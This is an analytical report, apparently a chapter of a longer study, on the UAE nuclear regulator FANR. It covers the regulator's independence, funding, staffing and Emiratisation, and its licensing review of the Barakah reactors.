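A government that controls a regulator's budget can weaken the regulator by paying for fewer reviewers and inspectors, even if it never interferes in a licensing decision. Fees from licence holders reduce that risk. Shaheen reports in *Nuclear watchdog resists deadline in Abu Dhabi plant evaluation* that FANR was funded by the federal government in 2010, but that Travers said it would soon charge ENEC and other applicants, such as operators of specialised medical equipment. By the end of 2011 the board had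 approved a proposal to raise most of the budget from fees.

Fees have a drawback too, because they make the regulator depend on the companies it regulates. The change matters less at Barakah than it would elsewhere, because a fee on ENEC only moves the cost from the federal government to a company owned by Abu Dhabi. FANR's board can only propose fees, and the Cabinet sets them. The UAE government's *Cabinet Resolution of 2022 Concerning the Fees of Licences* (2022) shows that the Cabinet was still doing so that year. The resolution covers work with naturally occurring radioactive material, which oil and gas production brings to the surface.

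So fees could make FANR's income steadier but could not remove it from the government's control. The IAEA team described the budget process but did not give the size of the budget, so it is hard to judge how tight that control was in practice. The team did find that the budget could be adjusted within the three years, which is useful to a regulator whose workload depends on when a company files its application.

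### Independence from the plant's owner

On paper, FANR is well separated from the nuclear industry. It has its own legal personality and accounts, and the IAEA team found no legal tie between it and any body that promotes nuclear power. But the state owns the plant, and the Cabinet appoints the people who decide whether it may run.

State-owned reactors are common, and under the IAEA's standards a regulator need not be entirely separate from government as long as it can make its decisions "without undue pressure or constraint". At Barakah, the most likely source of pressure was the schedule. ENEC planned to pour the first concrete on 1 July 2012 and to begin commercial operation on 1 May 2017.

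Travers answered that ENEC could set whatever targets it liked. "I don't see it binding to FANR," he told Shaheen before the review of the plant began. He expected the review to take roughly 18 months, depending on the quality of ENEC's application, and he expected nobody to second-guess FANR's safety judgements. In the same interview he praised the American design on which the Korean reactor is based, a design he knew from his earlier career. Most people who know reactor designs well enough to run such a review have opinions about them, though a sceptic could say his praise prejudged the case.

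In December 2011, the IAEA team asked FANR's senior managers whether FANR could build up its staff fast enough to keep pace with ENEC. It also asked how people would react to a delay if FANR couldn't keep up or wasn't convinced that the plant was safe. The managers were certain that they would not compromise safety to keep to ENEC's timetable. The team concluded that FANR's "effective independence" was "high and satisfactory".

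Most of the evidence for that finding came from interviews with staff at FANR and ENEC, which the team compared with experience in other countries. The team reported that senior managers had provided evidence of acting independently of the plan and that a board representative had confirmed their account, but it did not say what the evidence was. All these people had an interest in saying that FANR was independent. The reviewers were fairly open about this limit. They called the questions "currently hypothetical", and elsewhere in the report they gave the same judgement only "to the extent the Team can assess the situation". They probably could have done little else while FANR was still reviewing its first application to build a reactor.

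Later events give mixed evidence of FANR's independence. Construction of unit 1 began in the month ENEC had planned, about 18 months after it applied. That could reflect a well-planned review or one that made sure to finish on time. The later delay over the operator's unready staff is better evidence of independence, since a regulator controlled by the plant's owner could have approved them anyway. It would be stronger still if ENEC had been pressing for a licence at the time.

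### Doubts from academics

Two academics in the UAE gave different views of the new regulator in The National's *Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power*, published the week the government announced the law. Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, a political scientist at UAE University, welcomed the prospect of more transparency but doubted that the rules on conflicts of interest would work. He said the country already had many such rules, yet conflicts of interest appeared daily "at all levels of the Government", and he did not see how FANR would avoid them.

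Hamad Al Kaabi, the UAE's ambassador to the IAEA and deputy chairman of FANR's board, pointed out in the same article that the law bars board members from taking part, directly or indirectly, in regulated activity. But Abdulla had complained that people ignored such rules, so answering him would require evidence that board members obey this one, such as a case where a member withdrew from a decision or lost his seat over a conflict of interest.

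Justin Dargin, an energy specialist at the Dubai School of Government, described a business culture in which leaders and officials relied more on personal trust than on legal structures. He still expected FANR to work, because people in the United States and Europe would be watching every step. That is a more convincing reason for confidence than the conflict rules, since the UAE depended on foreign fuel, parts and expertise and had good reason to keep US and European governments satisfied. But foreign attention is likely to be greatest while a country is buying and building reactors, and a regulator has to do its job throughout an operating licence, which can last 60 years.

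Abu Dhabi also had a local precedent in the Regulation and Supervision Bureau, which it set up in 1998 to regulate the electricity and water industry. The bureau's head, Nick Carter, said it had full financial and regulatory independence. It would oversee the transmission of Barakah's power outside the plant. Abu Dhabi therefore had some experience of keeping a regulator independent, though much less is at stake in a decision about power lines than in a decision to delay four reactors.

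### The missing outside appeal

If FANR refuses an application or attaches conditions to a licence, the applicant can request a review under Article 28 from the board, which made the original decision. The IAEA team could not verify that an applicant could appeal to a court or any other third party, or that anyone else affected by a decision could appeal at all. IAEA standards call for a legal framework that provides for appeals, so the team suggested that the government and FANR develop or clarify a way for licensees and other stakeholders to appeal the board's decisions to an independent body.

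The team did not rule out a right of appeal. General UAE law might let a court hear a case that the Nuclear Law does not mention. But thirteen experienced regulators could not confirm such a right even with FANR's full cooperation, so it is unlikely to be of much use to a hospital that has lost its licence.

An outside appeal could also weaken FANR, depending on who heard it. If a minister could overturn a refusal, ENEC could take its complaints to the minister, and Travers could no longer expect FANR's safety judgements to stand. Courts in many countries avoid this problem by examining whether the regulator followed the law and gave proper reasons, while leaving the engineering judgements to the regulator. Such a court would be a check on FANR without giving the government a second chance to approve a plant that FANR had rejected.

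The lack of a clear appeal probably matters least to ENEC. Because the ruling emirate owns it, ENEC can make its case to the government informally, and it has good reason to if personal ties count for as much as Dargin said. A small clinic doesn't have that access. Someone who lives near Barakah and thinks FANR was wrong to grant a licence doesn't have it either, and can't use the Article 28 review, which is open only to applicants.

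### The enforcement regulation

FANR was still writing its general regulation on enforcement in 2026. Zawya reported that the board heard a progress report that year on the regulation, FANR-REG-18, which will set out how FANR uses corrective actions and administrative fines and penalties. It will apply to everyone whose activities the Nuclear Law regulates.

FANR did have some power to issue fines during those seventeen years. The Cabinet issued a resolution in 2015 on fines for breaking licence conditions, and some time after 2019 the UAE government drew up a list of administrative penalties for violations of the Nuclear Law. Under Article 11, FANR recommends the rules on fines and the Cabinet endorses them, so the government has a say in how much FANR can fine the government's own plant.

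A general regulation could still be useful. If FANR has to state in advance how it will respond to a given kind of breach, outsiders can compare how it treats Barakah with how it treats a hospital, provided it publishes enough about individual cases.

### A director general appointed by decree

In June 2026 the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, appointed Al Kaabi director general by federal decree, according to Gulf News' *Long-time FANR architect takes helm of UAE nuclear regulatory body*. Al Kaabi had been deputy chairman of the board since FANR was created in 2009. His predecessor, Christer Viktorsson, was still in the post that February, when he spoke to the press (Aletihad, *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals*, 2026).

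Articles 11 and 14 of the Nuclear Law give the board the power to make this appointment. MEED reported that the board made Travers director general in 2009, in one of its first decisions. The rule seems not to have changed by July 2025, when the UAE Government's legislation portal still listed the law as active and last updated on 10 September 2009, the day the president issued it.

That leaves several explanations for the decree. The government may have amended the law between July 2025 and June 2026. The board may have chosen Al Kaabi and the president only formalised its choice, or the president may have relied on a general power to appoint senior officials. Gulf News mentions neither a board decision nor a legal basis for the decree. If the board did choose him, little has changed beyond the added formality. If it didn't, the board has lost its most important power over FANR's management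 to the president, who also rules Abu Dhabi, the emirate that owns the plant.

According to the government portal's translation, the board can replace a director general for misconduct or for acting against FANR's interests. But a board that the Cabinet appoints would probably hesitate to dismiss someone the president chose. The president's backing might also make it easier for a director general to stand up to ENEC, but only for as long as the president wanted him to.

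Al Kaabi took part in all the programme's main milestones, so he has the experience for the job. But since April 2008 he had also served as the UAE's representative to the IAEA and its special representative for international nuclear cooperation. For most of that time, he was both a senior member of the body that licensed the reactors and one of the main diplomats for the programme that built them. The Nuclear Law bars board members from regulated activities, which do not include diplomacy. In 2011, he discussed matters relating to FANR's board with the IAEA's reviewers, during the visit in which they judged the regulator's independence satisfactory.

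## Hiring foreign experts and training Emiratis

Al Kaabi is the first Emirati to run FANR. Before him, an American and then a Swedish-Finnish physicist led it for a total of almost seventeen years. The UAE had officials to sit on the board, but almost nobody who had reviewed a reactor design or inspected a reactor under construction. FANR hired people with this experience from abroad and trained Emiratis alongside them, so that Emiratis could later take over many of their jobs.

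### The first recruits

William Travers and Christer Viktorsson, who each later led FANR, began working on it in 2008, before it legally existed. Travers had started his career as a radiological physicist at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and ran its operations from 1998 to 2004, according to MEED's *William Travers* (2013). He then worked in Vienna as special assistant to the IAEA official in charge of nuclear safety and security.

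Viktorsson was Travers' deputy for operations before succeeding him in June 2015. The National's *More Emiratis needed for UAE nuclear industry, says new chief* reports that he had made isotopes for cancer treatment in Finland and inspected welds and pipes in the Swedish nuclear industry. He joined the Swedish regulator shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and later worked on safety standards at the IAEA. Between them, the two men knew how to run a large regulator and how to inspect a nuclear plant.

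FANR had 17 staff in 2009, according to Viktorsson's slides in the IAEA's *Governing New Nuclear Power Programmes* (2021), a webinar for countries planning their first reactors. By November 2010 it had hired about 100 people, he wrote in Nuclear Engineering International. It had therefore added six or seven people a month for about a year. Some already worked in the UAE, including radiation protection staff FANR took over from one of the bodies it replaced. Most of its senior staff came from countries with long-established nuclear regulators.

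FANR could not rely on newly trained Emiratis to review the first two reactors. The programme offered its first scholarships in 2009, and a student who began a bachelor's degree that year would have graduated in about 2013, after FANR had granted the first construction licence in 2012.

Hiring slowed after the first year. Viktorsson expected FANR to have 200 staff by 2012, but it still had only 186 in 2015. An IAEA team that reviewed FANR in December 2011 reported that it had 128 staff at the end of that September and many vacancies. The team still thought FANR had enough people for its work at the time, if it included the outside contractors who were doing about half of the review of ENEC's application. It added that most regulators struggle to find enough qualified staff.

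The team worried that the reactors would distract FANR from hospitals and other users of radiation, but FANR's hiring plans did not neglect radiation safety. FANR planned to expand its radiation safety department from 29 people in September 2011 to 57 by the end of 2013. The nuclear safety department was to grow more slowly over the same period, from 27 to 48.

### Experts from many countries

By 2021 FANR employed people of 31 nationalities. It had roughly 78 foreign staff, so on average fewer than three came from each country. This gave FANR some protection, because no single foreign government could cripple it by calling its citizens home. ENEC, the plant's owner, was more exposed, because in 2011 it expected 50 to 75 percent of Barakah's operators to be Korean for at least ten years.

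Mixing people from so many countries causes problems because regulators have different habits. An American inspector is used to checking a plant against detailed rules, while a British one is more used to making the operator argue that its plant is safe, so they could examine the same pump and write quite different reports. FANR dealt with this by writing down its procedures early, in a management system that Viktorsson said helped staff do things "the FANR way". It hired a facilitator to help develop a common culture, and managers met staff every week to discuss progress. FANR also created the post of chief scientist, whose duties included proposing a way forward when its experts strongly disagreed.

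ENEC, the plant's owner, also hired foreigners. In 2010 Nuclear Engineering International reported that its senior recruits included Jeffrey Benjamin, a former executive of CH2M Hill, an American engineering company with a ten-year consulting contract on the programme. Experienced foreigners at FANR and ENEC probably found technical discussions easier because they knew the same codes and kinds of plant. But people in a small international profession may later want jobs from one another. Under FANR's staff rules, employees were to avoid conflicts between their own interests and FANR's. This covers the problem in principle, but an employer can't easily detect an expert's hope of a future job.

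The pay and contract lengths of FANR's foreign experts are difficult to establish. The pay of Emirati trainees is better documented. An undated *Job Vacancy Form* from the careers centre of United Arab Emirates University advertised ten posts at FANR for newly graduated Emirati engineers, with a salary of 35,000 to 40,000 dirhams (about $9,500 to $10,900). The form doesn't give a pay period, but the salary is almost certainly monthly, since it would be very low for a year's work by an engineer in Abu Dhabi.

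If so, FANR was offering new graduates well over $100,000 a year, and they would spend at least the first eighteen months in training. It asked for very good English and a grade point average above 2.5. The high pay and low grade requirement suggest that FANR was struggling to attract enough Emirati engineers.

### "Also a vulnerability"

The IAEA team admired the people FANR had hired. It reported that most of the original senior foreigners had stayed, and credited them with keeping competence high. But it wrote that although they solved the problem for now, their high proportion was "also a vulnerability".

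The team did not spell out the danger of relying on foreign experts, but such experts can go home when a contract ends or a better offer arrives, and a regional crisis might make many of them leave at once. The team may have had a crisis in mind when it wrote that Emirati staff should be able to assure safety "in all potential circumstances". Experts who leave also take their memory of why FANR accepted a particular argument about the plant. Inspectors may need that knowledge decades later.

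FANR also depended on key individuals, whatever their nationality. The team advised it to watch the "depth" of its staff in important areas and to plan for succession. For example, the coordinator of FANR's management system appeared to work alone and, according to the job description, reported to a manager whose post no longer seemed to exist. If a regulator writes down its procedures so that it can survive losing staff, it probably should not rely on one person to maintain them.

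To remedy this, the team wanted Emiratis to replace more of the foreigners, a policy known across the Gulf states by names such as Emiratisation. But it thought full Emiratisation was neither realistic nor desirable, because foreign expertise was valuable to the country. That seems right for a small nuclear programme. FANR oversees four reactors of a single design, and people who have worked elsewhere have seen things go wrong that an inspector at Barakah may never encounter.

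The IAEA review team advised FANR and the other organisations to consider targets for developing Emirati staff. It wanted "a reasonable percentage of Emiratis at all levels", at a pace that would not put safety at risk, with more Emiratis in senior technical posts. It did not name a percentage, and its advice was a suggestion, which carries less weight in IAEA reviews than a recommendation.

When IAEA reviewers returned in 2015, they found that FANR had addressed 43 of the 48 findings from 2011. But Viktorsson told The National that year that the country "cannot rely completely on us expatriates" and that FANR had to push Emiratisation harder. About 57 percent of the staff were Emirati by then, and he didn't say how high the share should go.

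### Scholarships and the choice of employer

FANR, ENEC and Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi ran the first stage of training together. In 2009 they offered 38 full scholarships in nuclear engineering, 33 for bachelor's degrees and five for master's degrees. By December 2011 the programme was supporting 166 students in the UAE and abroad. In return, each student had to work for FANR or ENEC for five years after graduating.

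Graduates could choose to work for the regulator or the plant's owner, depending on vacancies, and the two offered comparable terms. The IAEA team identified this as a good practice. An operator can usually afford to pay more than its regulator, so in many countries the best engineers join the company and the regulator's staff end up inspecting people who know more than they do. Offering comparable terms removed this problem for graduates starting their careers.

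FANR could still lose experienced engineers to ENEC. An engineer with five years at FANR knows how the regulator makes decisions, which makes them valuable to ENEC, and the service obligation didn't tie graduates to FANR. Equal starting pay did not determine what either employer would offer ten years later. Because of the shared training route, an inspector may also have sat in the same classes as the person being inspected. That can help them speak frankly, but it can also make the inspector reluctant to report a friend's mistake.

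Khalifa University produced fewer nuclear specialists than the UAE's nuclear programme needed. In 2011 the UAE estimated that the programme would need 2,300 qualified people by 2020. The university opened its nuclear engineering department in September 2010, and ten years later 73 students had graduated, according to slides that Ahmed Alkaabi, an assistant professor there, presented at the IAEA webinar. Three had doctorates, 39 had master's degrees and 31 were undergraduates, who could take nuclear engineering only as a minor alongside another engineering degree. FANR, ENEC and Nawah all wanted these graduates.

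So most Emiratis in the industry had to come from other subjects. FANR's notice for trainees invited civil, mechanical, electrical, chemical and environmental engineers. Even then, Viktorsson said in 2015, few people offered jobs accepted them, because nuclear engineering "was considered a new discipline in this country". FANR took interns from Khalifa University and the University of Sharjah, moved them between departments and offered them jobs at the end. It also recruited many women, who made up 45 percent of its staff by early 2025.

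### Turning engineers into regulators

Because an engineering degree doesn't teach people how to regulate, FANR set up the Developee Engineers Programme, a one-year course for new recruits. Nine engineers from Emirati universities joined in early 2016, as World Nuclear News' *UAE trains nuclear regulators* (2016) reported. They began with a two-week orientation and an introduction to nuclear engineering, the first part of a ten-module programme. The National's *Nine Emirati graduates to join nuclear training programme* reported that they would then rotate between jobs, go on a study tour abroad and finish with an IAEA course in nuclear management.

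The programme was small. Its third group had seven graduates, according to Gulf News' *7 more Emiratis join UAE's nuclear sector*, and by April 2021 about 30 people had completed it. FANR then had around 167 Emirati employees, so even if every graduate had stayed, they would have made up less than a fifth of that number. The rest came through other routes, such as scholarships, FANR's ordinary recruitment or the older radiation bodies.

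*Young Talents in the UAE's Regulator* (Al Mheiri, 2024), a set of slides that a young Emirati employee presented in February 2024, describes the later stages of training for recruits who want to become inspectors. FANR runs a qualification programme and refresher courses for inspectors, who also receive training from the Ministry of Justice. It sends staff to work as resident inspectors and pairs them with mentors. Some take courses in France on reactor fuel, materials and the computer codes that simulate accidents, and FANR sponsors further degrees up to a doctorate.

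FANR also lends staff to the US regulator and to the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, which reviews reactors for the South Korean government. In 2010 Viktorsson expected secondments in the other direction, to FANR, to begin in 2011. The link with the Korean institute was especially useful because the institute had already reviewed the plant whose design Barakah would copy. But Emiratis who learn the design from its first reviewers may also learn to overlook whatever those reviewers missed. Secondments to the United States and courses in France reduce that risk somewhat.

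The foreign experts had to mentor Emiratis while reviewing the application for Barakah, when FANR already had too few people. They also had a personal reason to teach slowly, since a mentor who trains a good successor may no longer be needed. This reason was probably weak at first, because FANR hardly reduced its foreign staff until 2021.

Eight FANR employees completed a 25-week management course for senior reactor operators, which FANR ran with Nawah, the company it regulates, according to the trade publication OGN. Nobody knows Barakah's systems better than Nawah, and inspectors who have studied the plant as operators do will ask better questions. But if they learn from Nawah what normal operation looks like, they may also come to share its view of what is acceptable. The course is probably worth that risk, because the French, American and Korean training gives inspectors other views to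 compare with Nawah's.

### Adding Emiratis, then replacing foreigners

FANR's leaders have often cited the share of Emiratis on the staff as a measure of progress. Besides the figures for 2015 and April 2021, there is a count from April 2016 in the journalist Thomson's account of a FANR presentation at an IAEA conference in Vienna. It matches the 62 percent in FANR's annual report for 2016, a figure that Gulf News published in *Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator’s workforce*. Emirates 24|7 published the figures for 2018, and Lokmat Times' *Emiratis represent 74 per cent of FANR’s workforce* (2023) gives those for 2022.

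The other figures come from Viktorsson. He gave those for September 2021 in an article on a UAE government website, *Emirati Nuclear Experts leading UAE's future nuclear energy* (Viktorsson, 2021). He gave those for early 2025 and February 2026 at press briefings, which Rasheed, in *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*, and Aletihad reported.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the totals and percentages, except for April 2016, for which FANR gave the actual numbers. FANR rounded the percentages, so the calculated figures could be off by one or two people.

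| Date | Staff | Emirati share | Emiratis | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 186 | About 57% | 106 | 80 |
| April 2016 | 202 | 62% | 125 | 77 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 159 | 82 |
| April 2021 | 245 | 68% | 167 | 78 |
| September 2021 | Over 245 | 72% | 176 | 69 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | 184 | 64 |
| Early 2025 | 254 | 76% | 193 | 61 |
| February 2026 | 245 | 79% | 194 | 51 |

Between 2015 and April 2021, the Emirati share of FANR's staff rose by eleven percentage points. FANR gained about 61 Emiratis and lost about two foreigners. Adding Emiratis rather than replacing foreigners with them was expensive, but it was a sensible way to transfer knowledge, because new recruits could learn from experts who were still there.

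FANR had the same number of staff in February 2026 as in April 2021, but with about 27 more Emiratis and 27 fewer foreigners. It was replacing foreigners with Emiratis over those five years, though each departing expert did not necessarily hand over to an Emirati with the same skills.

The percentage can be misleading. In the last year of the table, from early 2025 to February 2026, the Emirati share rose from 76 to 79 percent because about ten foreigners left, while the number of Emiratis at FANR stayed almost the same. Some of those who left may have finished their work once all four reactors were running, and others may have taken knowledge that FANR still needed, but the percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

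### Who holds the senior posts

The IAEA team had asked for Emiratis "at all levels", so the Emirati share of the whole staff doesn't show whether FANR followed its advice. Some Emiratis rose quickly, and by 2015 they headed departments including security and inspections. According to NRC's *Sara Rashad Al Saadi*, a biography on the US regulator's website, Al Saadi began her career at FANR in early 2010 and became nuclear safety director, in charge of licensing, safety assessments and inspections. Jamila Alsuwaidi, who also joined in 2010, became an acting manager in safety assessment and earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at Khalifa University, according to NRC's *Jamila Khamis Alsuwaidi*.

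These careers show that a recruit can become a senior regulator, but not how often this happens, because conference websites that list FANR's directors leave out recruits who left after three years.

In September 2021, Emiratis probably held 43 percent of all leadership posts at FANR. Viktorsson wrote that 43 percent of Emiratis were "holding leadership position", which taken literally would mean about 76 Emirati leaders in an organisation of some 245 people. That is very unlikely, because he wrote in the same article that FANR's leadership programme had assessed 40 directors, managers and possible successors since 2019.

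On that reading, foreigners made up 28 percent of FANR's staff in 2021, twelve years after its creation, but held 57 percent of the leadership posts. The overall Emirati share therefore made FANR look less dependent on foreigners than it was. This gap is roughly what one would expect if FANR had hired foreigners near the top and Emiratis mainly as beginners, who take time to become directors.

Viktorsson became director general at 66 and held the post for more than ten years. His long service kept a great deal of knowledge at FANR, and in that sense the foreign expert was a more stable employee than the IAEA team had feared. But FANR also depended all that time on a man past the usual retirement age, so the team's advice about succession applied to him as much as to anyone. According to Aletihad's *UAE President issues Federal Decree appointing Director-General* (2026), Al Kaabi succeeded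 him with the rank of a ministry undersecretary. Al Kaabi came from the board, not the technical staff.

### How many Emiratis left

Viktorsson acknowledged in 2015 that some Emiratis had left FANR. He did not know exactly why, but thought they might not have seen a career ahead of them. He promised more systematic training and mentoring so that Emirati staff could "see career ladders". The leadership programme that began in 2019 was one response.

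A rough estimate from staff figures is that around 14 Emiratis left FANR between September 2021 and the end of 2022. FANR recruited 22 Emiratis in 2022, but its Emirati staff grew by only about eight over the whole period. The number who left would be higher if FANR also hired Emiratis in late 2021, and rounding could move the estimate by a few people either way.

That is a loss of about 6 percent a year, which would not worry most employers. It matters more at FANR because a new engineer needs at least a year of training to become useful, and much longer to become a good inspector. The estimate also counts a retiring clerk the same as a reactor analyst who moved to Nawah. That analyst would still be working on nuclear safety in the UAE, so the country would keep the skill even though its regulator had lost it.

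### Technical posts and competence

Thomson's figures for April 2016 are more informative than most because they divide the staff by type of work:

| | Emiratis | Foreigners | Emirati share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 83 | 63 | 57% |
| Administration | 35 | 7 | 83% |
| Director general's office | 7 | 7 | 50% |

Most of FANR's foreign staff worked in operations, which included the safety departments and did the regulating. Emiratis were already a majority there. Their share was higher in FANR as a whole because administration was so heavily Emirati, but only by five percentage points.

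But not all operations staff were nuclear engineers. When the nine trainees joined early that year, The National reported that FANR employed 34 other Emirati engineers and health physicists (specialists in protecting people from radiation). Including the trainees, that makes 43, about half of the 83 Emiratis in operations. The newspaper also reported that 26 Emirati staff had master's degrees or doctorates in the nuclear field. So the 62 percent that FANR published in 2016 included a much smaller group of Emiratis who could examine a reactor's safety case.

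That group is hard to track because FANR has described it differently over time. In September 2021 Viktorsson counted 79 Emiratis who specialised in nuclear safety, security, non-proliferation and radiation safety. In February 2026 he said that 73 percent of Emirati staff had technical roles, which comes to about 141 people. FANR's entire Emirati staff grew by only about 18 between those dates, so it can't have added 62 specialists by hiring alone. Unless it moved dozens of people out of administration, "technical roles" must include jobs that Viktorsson left out in 2021, perhaps in computing or laboratories.

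Even with a loose definition, the 2026 figure indicates progress. If all 51 remaining foreigners had technical roles, Emiratis would still have held about 141 of 192 such posts, or 73 percent, compared with 57 percent of operations posts in 2016. Emiratis also made up 78 percent of inspectors, which is better evidence because inspectors have to complete a qualification programme. FANR had qualified more than 90 inspectors by February 2026. The inspector figure doesn't cover the analysts who check the operator's accident calculations, whose work takes longer to learn.

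Nationality is a poor measure of skill. A foreigner who arrived last year may have seen ten reactors but knows little about Barakah, while Al Saadi has worked on the plant since ENEC was looking for a site. The vulnerability that the IAEA team identified in 2011 should shrink as Emiratis from the early intakes gain experience, because they are less likely than foreigners to leave the country. But FANR could lose experience of other reactors as the number of foreigners falls. It can replace some of that through secondments, though a few months in an American or Korean office provide less experience than a career there.

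Whether FANR can now do work it once paid outsiders to do is a more direct sign of competence than a rise in the Emirati share. In 2016 it was identifying the staff and skills it would need to rely less on outside technical support. Five years later Viktorsson told the IAEA webinar that FANR no longer depended on such support for licensing or inspection. But this is the claim of the man in charge, and he made it after FANR had completed its largest and hardest review with contractors' help.

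## Licensing four reactors with a new staff

FANR's hardest review was of ENEC's application to build the first two reactors at Barakah. ENEC filed the application in December 2010, when FANR was fifteen months old, and FANR approved it in July 2012. FANR had help from contractors and from the South Korean regulator, which had already reviewed almost the same plant.

ENEC needed a series of licences before it could run four reactors. The table combines dates from ENEC's *Regulatory Licenses* with the IAEA team's more exact dates for 2010.

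| Licence from FANR | ENEC applied | FANR granted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site selection | 2 February 2010 | 28 February 2010 | 26 days |
| Site preparation | 21 April 2010 | 8 July 2010 | 11 weeks |
| Manufacture of major parts | 21 April 2010 | 8 July 2010 | 11 weeks |
| Construction, units 1 and 2 | 27 December 2010 | 17 July 2012 | Over 18 months |
| Construction, units 3 and 4 | March 2013 | September 2014 | 18 months |
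| Operation, unit 1 | March 2015 | February 2020 | About 5 years |
| Operation, unit 2 | March 2015 | March 2021 | 6 years |
| Operation, unit 3 | March 2017 | June 2022 | Over 5 years |
| Operation, unit 4 | March 2017 | By March 2024 | At most 7 years |

ENEC gives no date for unit 4's operating licence, but the reactor needed the licence before it could start generating electricity in March 2024.

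### Starting work before the design had approval

The site selection licence let ENEC study and compare possible sites, but it did not establish that any of them was suitable for a reactor. The Nuclear Law required this licence, although the IAEA team remarked that few countries require one. FANR had no regulation on what an application should contain, so it sent ENEC a letter explaining what it wanted. It did the same for the next two licences.

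The site preparation licence covered work unrelated to nuclear safety, such as building roads for construction vehicles. One of its eight conditions was that the work must not make the plant less safe later. FANR assessed the site itself as part of the construction review.

ENEC also asked FANR for permission to have 13 items made early, including the reactor vessels, steam generators and coolant pumps. A reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel, takes years to make. If the manufacturer had waited for FANR to approve the whole plant, the vessel would have arrived long after the builders needed it. FANR sent two requests for more information, one about industrial codes and one about quality assurance, and granted the licence in July 2010. It later added items to the list.

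ENEC was spending heavily on a plant that FANR had not yet approved. Nuclear Engineering International reported that by the summer of 2012 ENEC had excavated the ground for units 1 and 2, built breakwaters and a wharf, and laid reinforcing steel for the foundations. FANR was still free to reject the design, but each step made a refusal more expensive for the emirate that owned ENEC, which can put pressure on a regulator even if nobody mentions it.

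The arrangement did give FANR some practice. The manufacturing licence gave its inspectors access to the factories, and they visited Doosan, the Korean company making the large parts, with inspectors from the Korean regulator. By the time construction began, they had inspected components for Barakah.

### How FANR handled 9,000 pages

The construction application of 27 December 2010 contained a preliminary safety analysis report of 21 chapters and more than 9,000 pages. The report was preliminary because some of the detailed design was unfinished. FANR also reviewed a security plan, a non-proliferation plan, a report on severe accidents and a study of what would happen if an aircraft hit the plant.

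FANR first checked that the application was complete. It then divided the review into seven packages of related subjects, with an eighth to combine the results. A FANR employee led each of the seven, with a counterpart from a contractor. Reviewers worked from written instructions for each chapter, based on the US regulator's standard review plan. Under these instructions, they were to follow FANR's requirements where those differed from American ones.

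Suppose a contractor in Germany could not tell from the section on emergency cooling how ENEC had calculated the flow of water. The contractor would draft a formal request for additional information, which the FANR leader of the package could approve, rewrite or reject. FANR sent approved requests to ENEC, which had to answer in writing. FANR met ENEC every week, and its staff could discuss the question with ENEC and KEPCO engineers at a workshop, but FANR closed technical questions only through the formal correspondence. This left a record of what ENEC had said and why FANR had accepted it.

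Nuclear Engineering International reported in July 2012 that FANR had asked ENEC almost 2,000 questions, and in September that it had asked 1,600. Some were only requests for clearer wording, so the two figures may have been counted differently.

The contractors drafted most of the findings, and FANR staff checked and finished them. The resulting safety evaluation report was more than 2,500 pages long and covered 223 review areas. FANR was responsible for its conclusions. The board then voted on the licence.

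### Two levels of review

FANR examined some of the 9,000 pages more closely than others. Barakah's reference plant, Shin Kori units 3 and 4 in South Korea, has the same type of reactor, the APR1400. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety had already reviewed that plant, and South Korea had issued a construction permit in 2008, according to the UAE's report to an international nuclear safety meeting (IAEA, 2012). FANR sorted every section of ENEC's report into one of two categories, depending on how far it could use the Korean work.

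In Category 1, FANR did its own independent review. A section went into this category if any one of the following applied:

- It involved new technology with a significant effect on nuclear safety.
- Operating experience or research had revealed something important for safety since the Korean regulator accepted the design.
- The equipment or activity contributed significantly to the plant's overall risk.
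- Conditions in the UAE were different.
- The design departed from the reference plant in some other way.

In Category 2, FANR's review mainly meant "taking ownership" of the Korean assessment, as the IAEA team put it. A section had to pass five tests to qualify. ENEC's documents had to be adequate, the Korean requirements had to satisfy FANR's own, and the Korean regulator had to have explained the technical basis for its judgement. In addition, neither design nor operation could have changed in a way that significantly affected safety. A section that failed any test went back to Category 1.

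About 40 percent of the report went into Category 1 and 60 percent into Category 2. The second figure overstates how much FANR depended on the Koreans, because anything that added much to the plant's risk was supposed to get an independent review. Category 2 would therefore have contained more of the routine systems.

Sorting the sections required judgement. A FANR panel chaired by the director of nuclear safety approved the categories on 7 December 2010, twenty days before ENEC filed the application. FANR must have worked from drafts or from the Korean documents, and could not yet have known whether the final text was adequate, which was the first test for Category 2. Reviewers could presumably move a section to another category later if they found a problem. But FANR had few reviewers when the panel divided up the work, which gave the panel a reason to find the Korean assessment good enough.

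The larger risk in using someone else's review is repeating its mistakes. If the Korean reviewers had overlooked a flaw in a routine system, FANR would probably have overlooked it too. The APR1400 also had no operating record that could have exposed such a flaw, because the reference plant was still under construction in 2012.

### Heat, sand and aircraft

The differences between the two sites affected much of the equipment. Gulf seawater is warmer than the water around South Korea, so it removes less heat. Barakah needed a larger condenser, which turns steam back into water, and larger pipes to bring in seawater and discharge it. The designers also added a system that mixes cool seawater into the discharge, because the water returning to the Gulf must be no more than 5°C warmer than its surroundings. They raised the output of each emergency diesel generator from 8,000 to 8,700 kilowatts.

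Sandstorms can clog ventilation, so the plant got sand traps and filters. Because the soil is corrosive, the designers replaced iron with plastic in the buried pipes that carry water for firefighting. The UAE's grid runs at 50 hertz and South Korea's at 60, so the main turbine had to turn at 1,500 revolutions a minute instead of 1,800. The frequency also affects how much water the pumps push through the reactor, so reviewers have to check again that the fuel stays cool.

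FANR also required Barakah to withstand the impact of a large commercial aircraft, which demanded more protection than the plant it was modeled on had. Nuclear Engineering International reported that this is why the walls of the containment and auxiliary buildings are thicker than in the original design. (The containment is the concrete building around the reactor, meant to hold in radioactive material if everything inside it fails.)

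### The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety

FANR signed an arrangement with the Korean institute in May 2010, five months after KEPCO won the contract. Under the arrangement, the institute gave FANR its safety evaluations of Shin Kori and of the standard APR1400 design, along with the Korean regulations they were based on. The managers of the two bodies met twice a year. The institute also trained FANR staff and supported FANR's inspections of Korean factories.

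The most useful part was probably the right to ask questions. An evaluation report may list a pump support as acceptable without giving the reviewer's reasons. FANR could formally request those reasons from the institute, and it had sent about 1,100 such requests by the end of the construction review. This is some evidence that its staff did more than sign off the Korean work, although the total alone does not show how searching the questions were.

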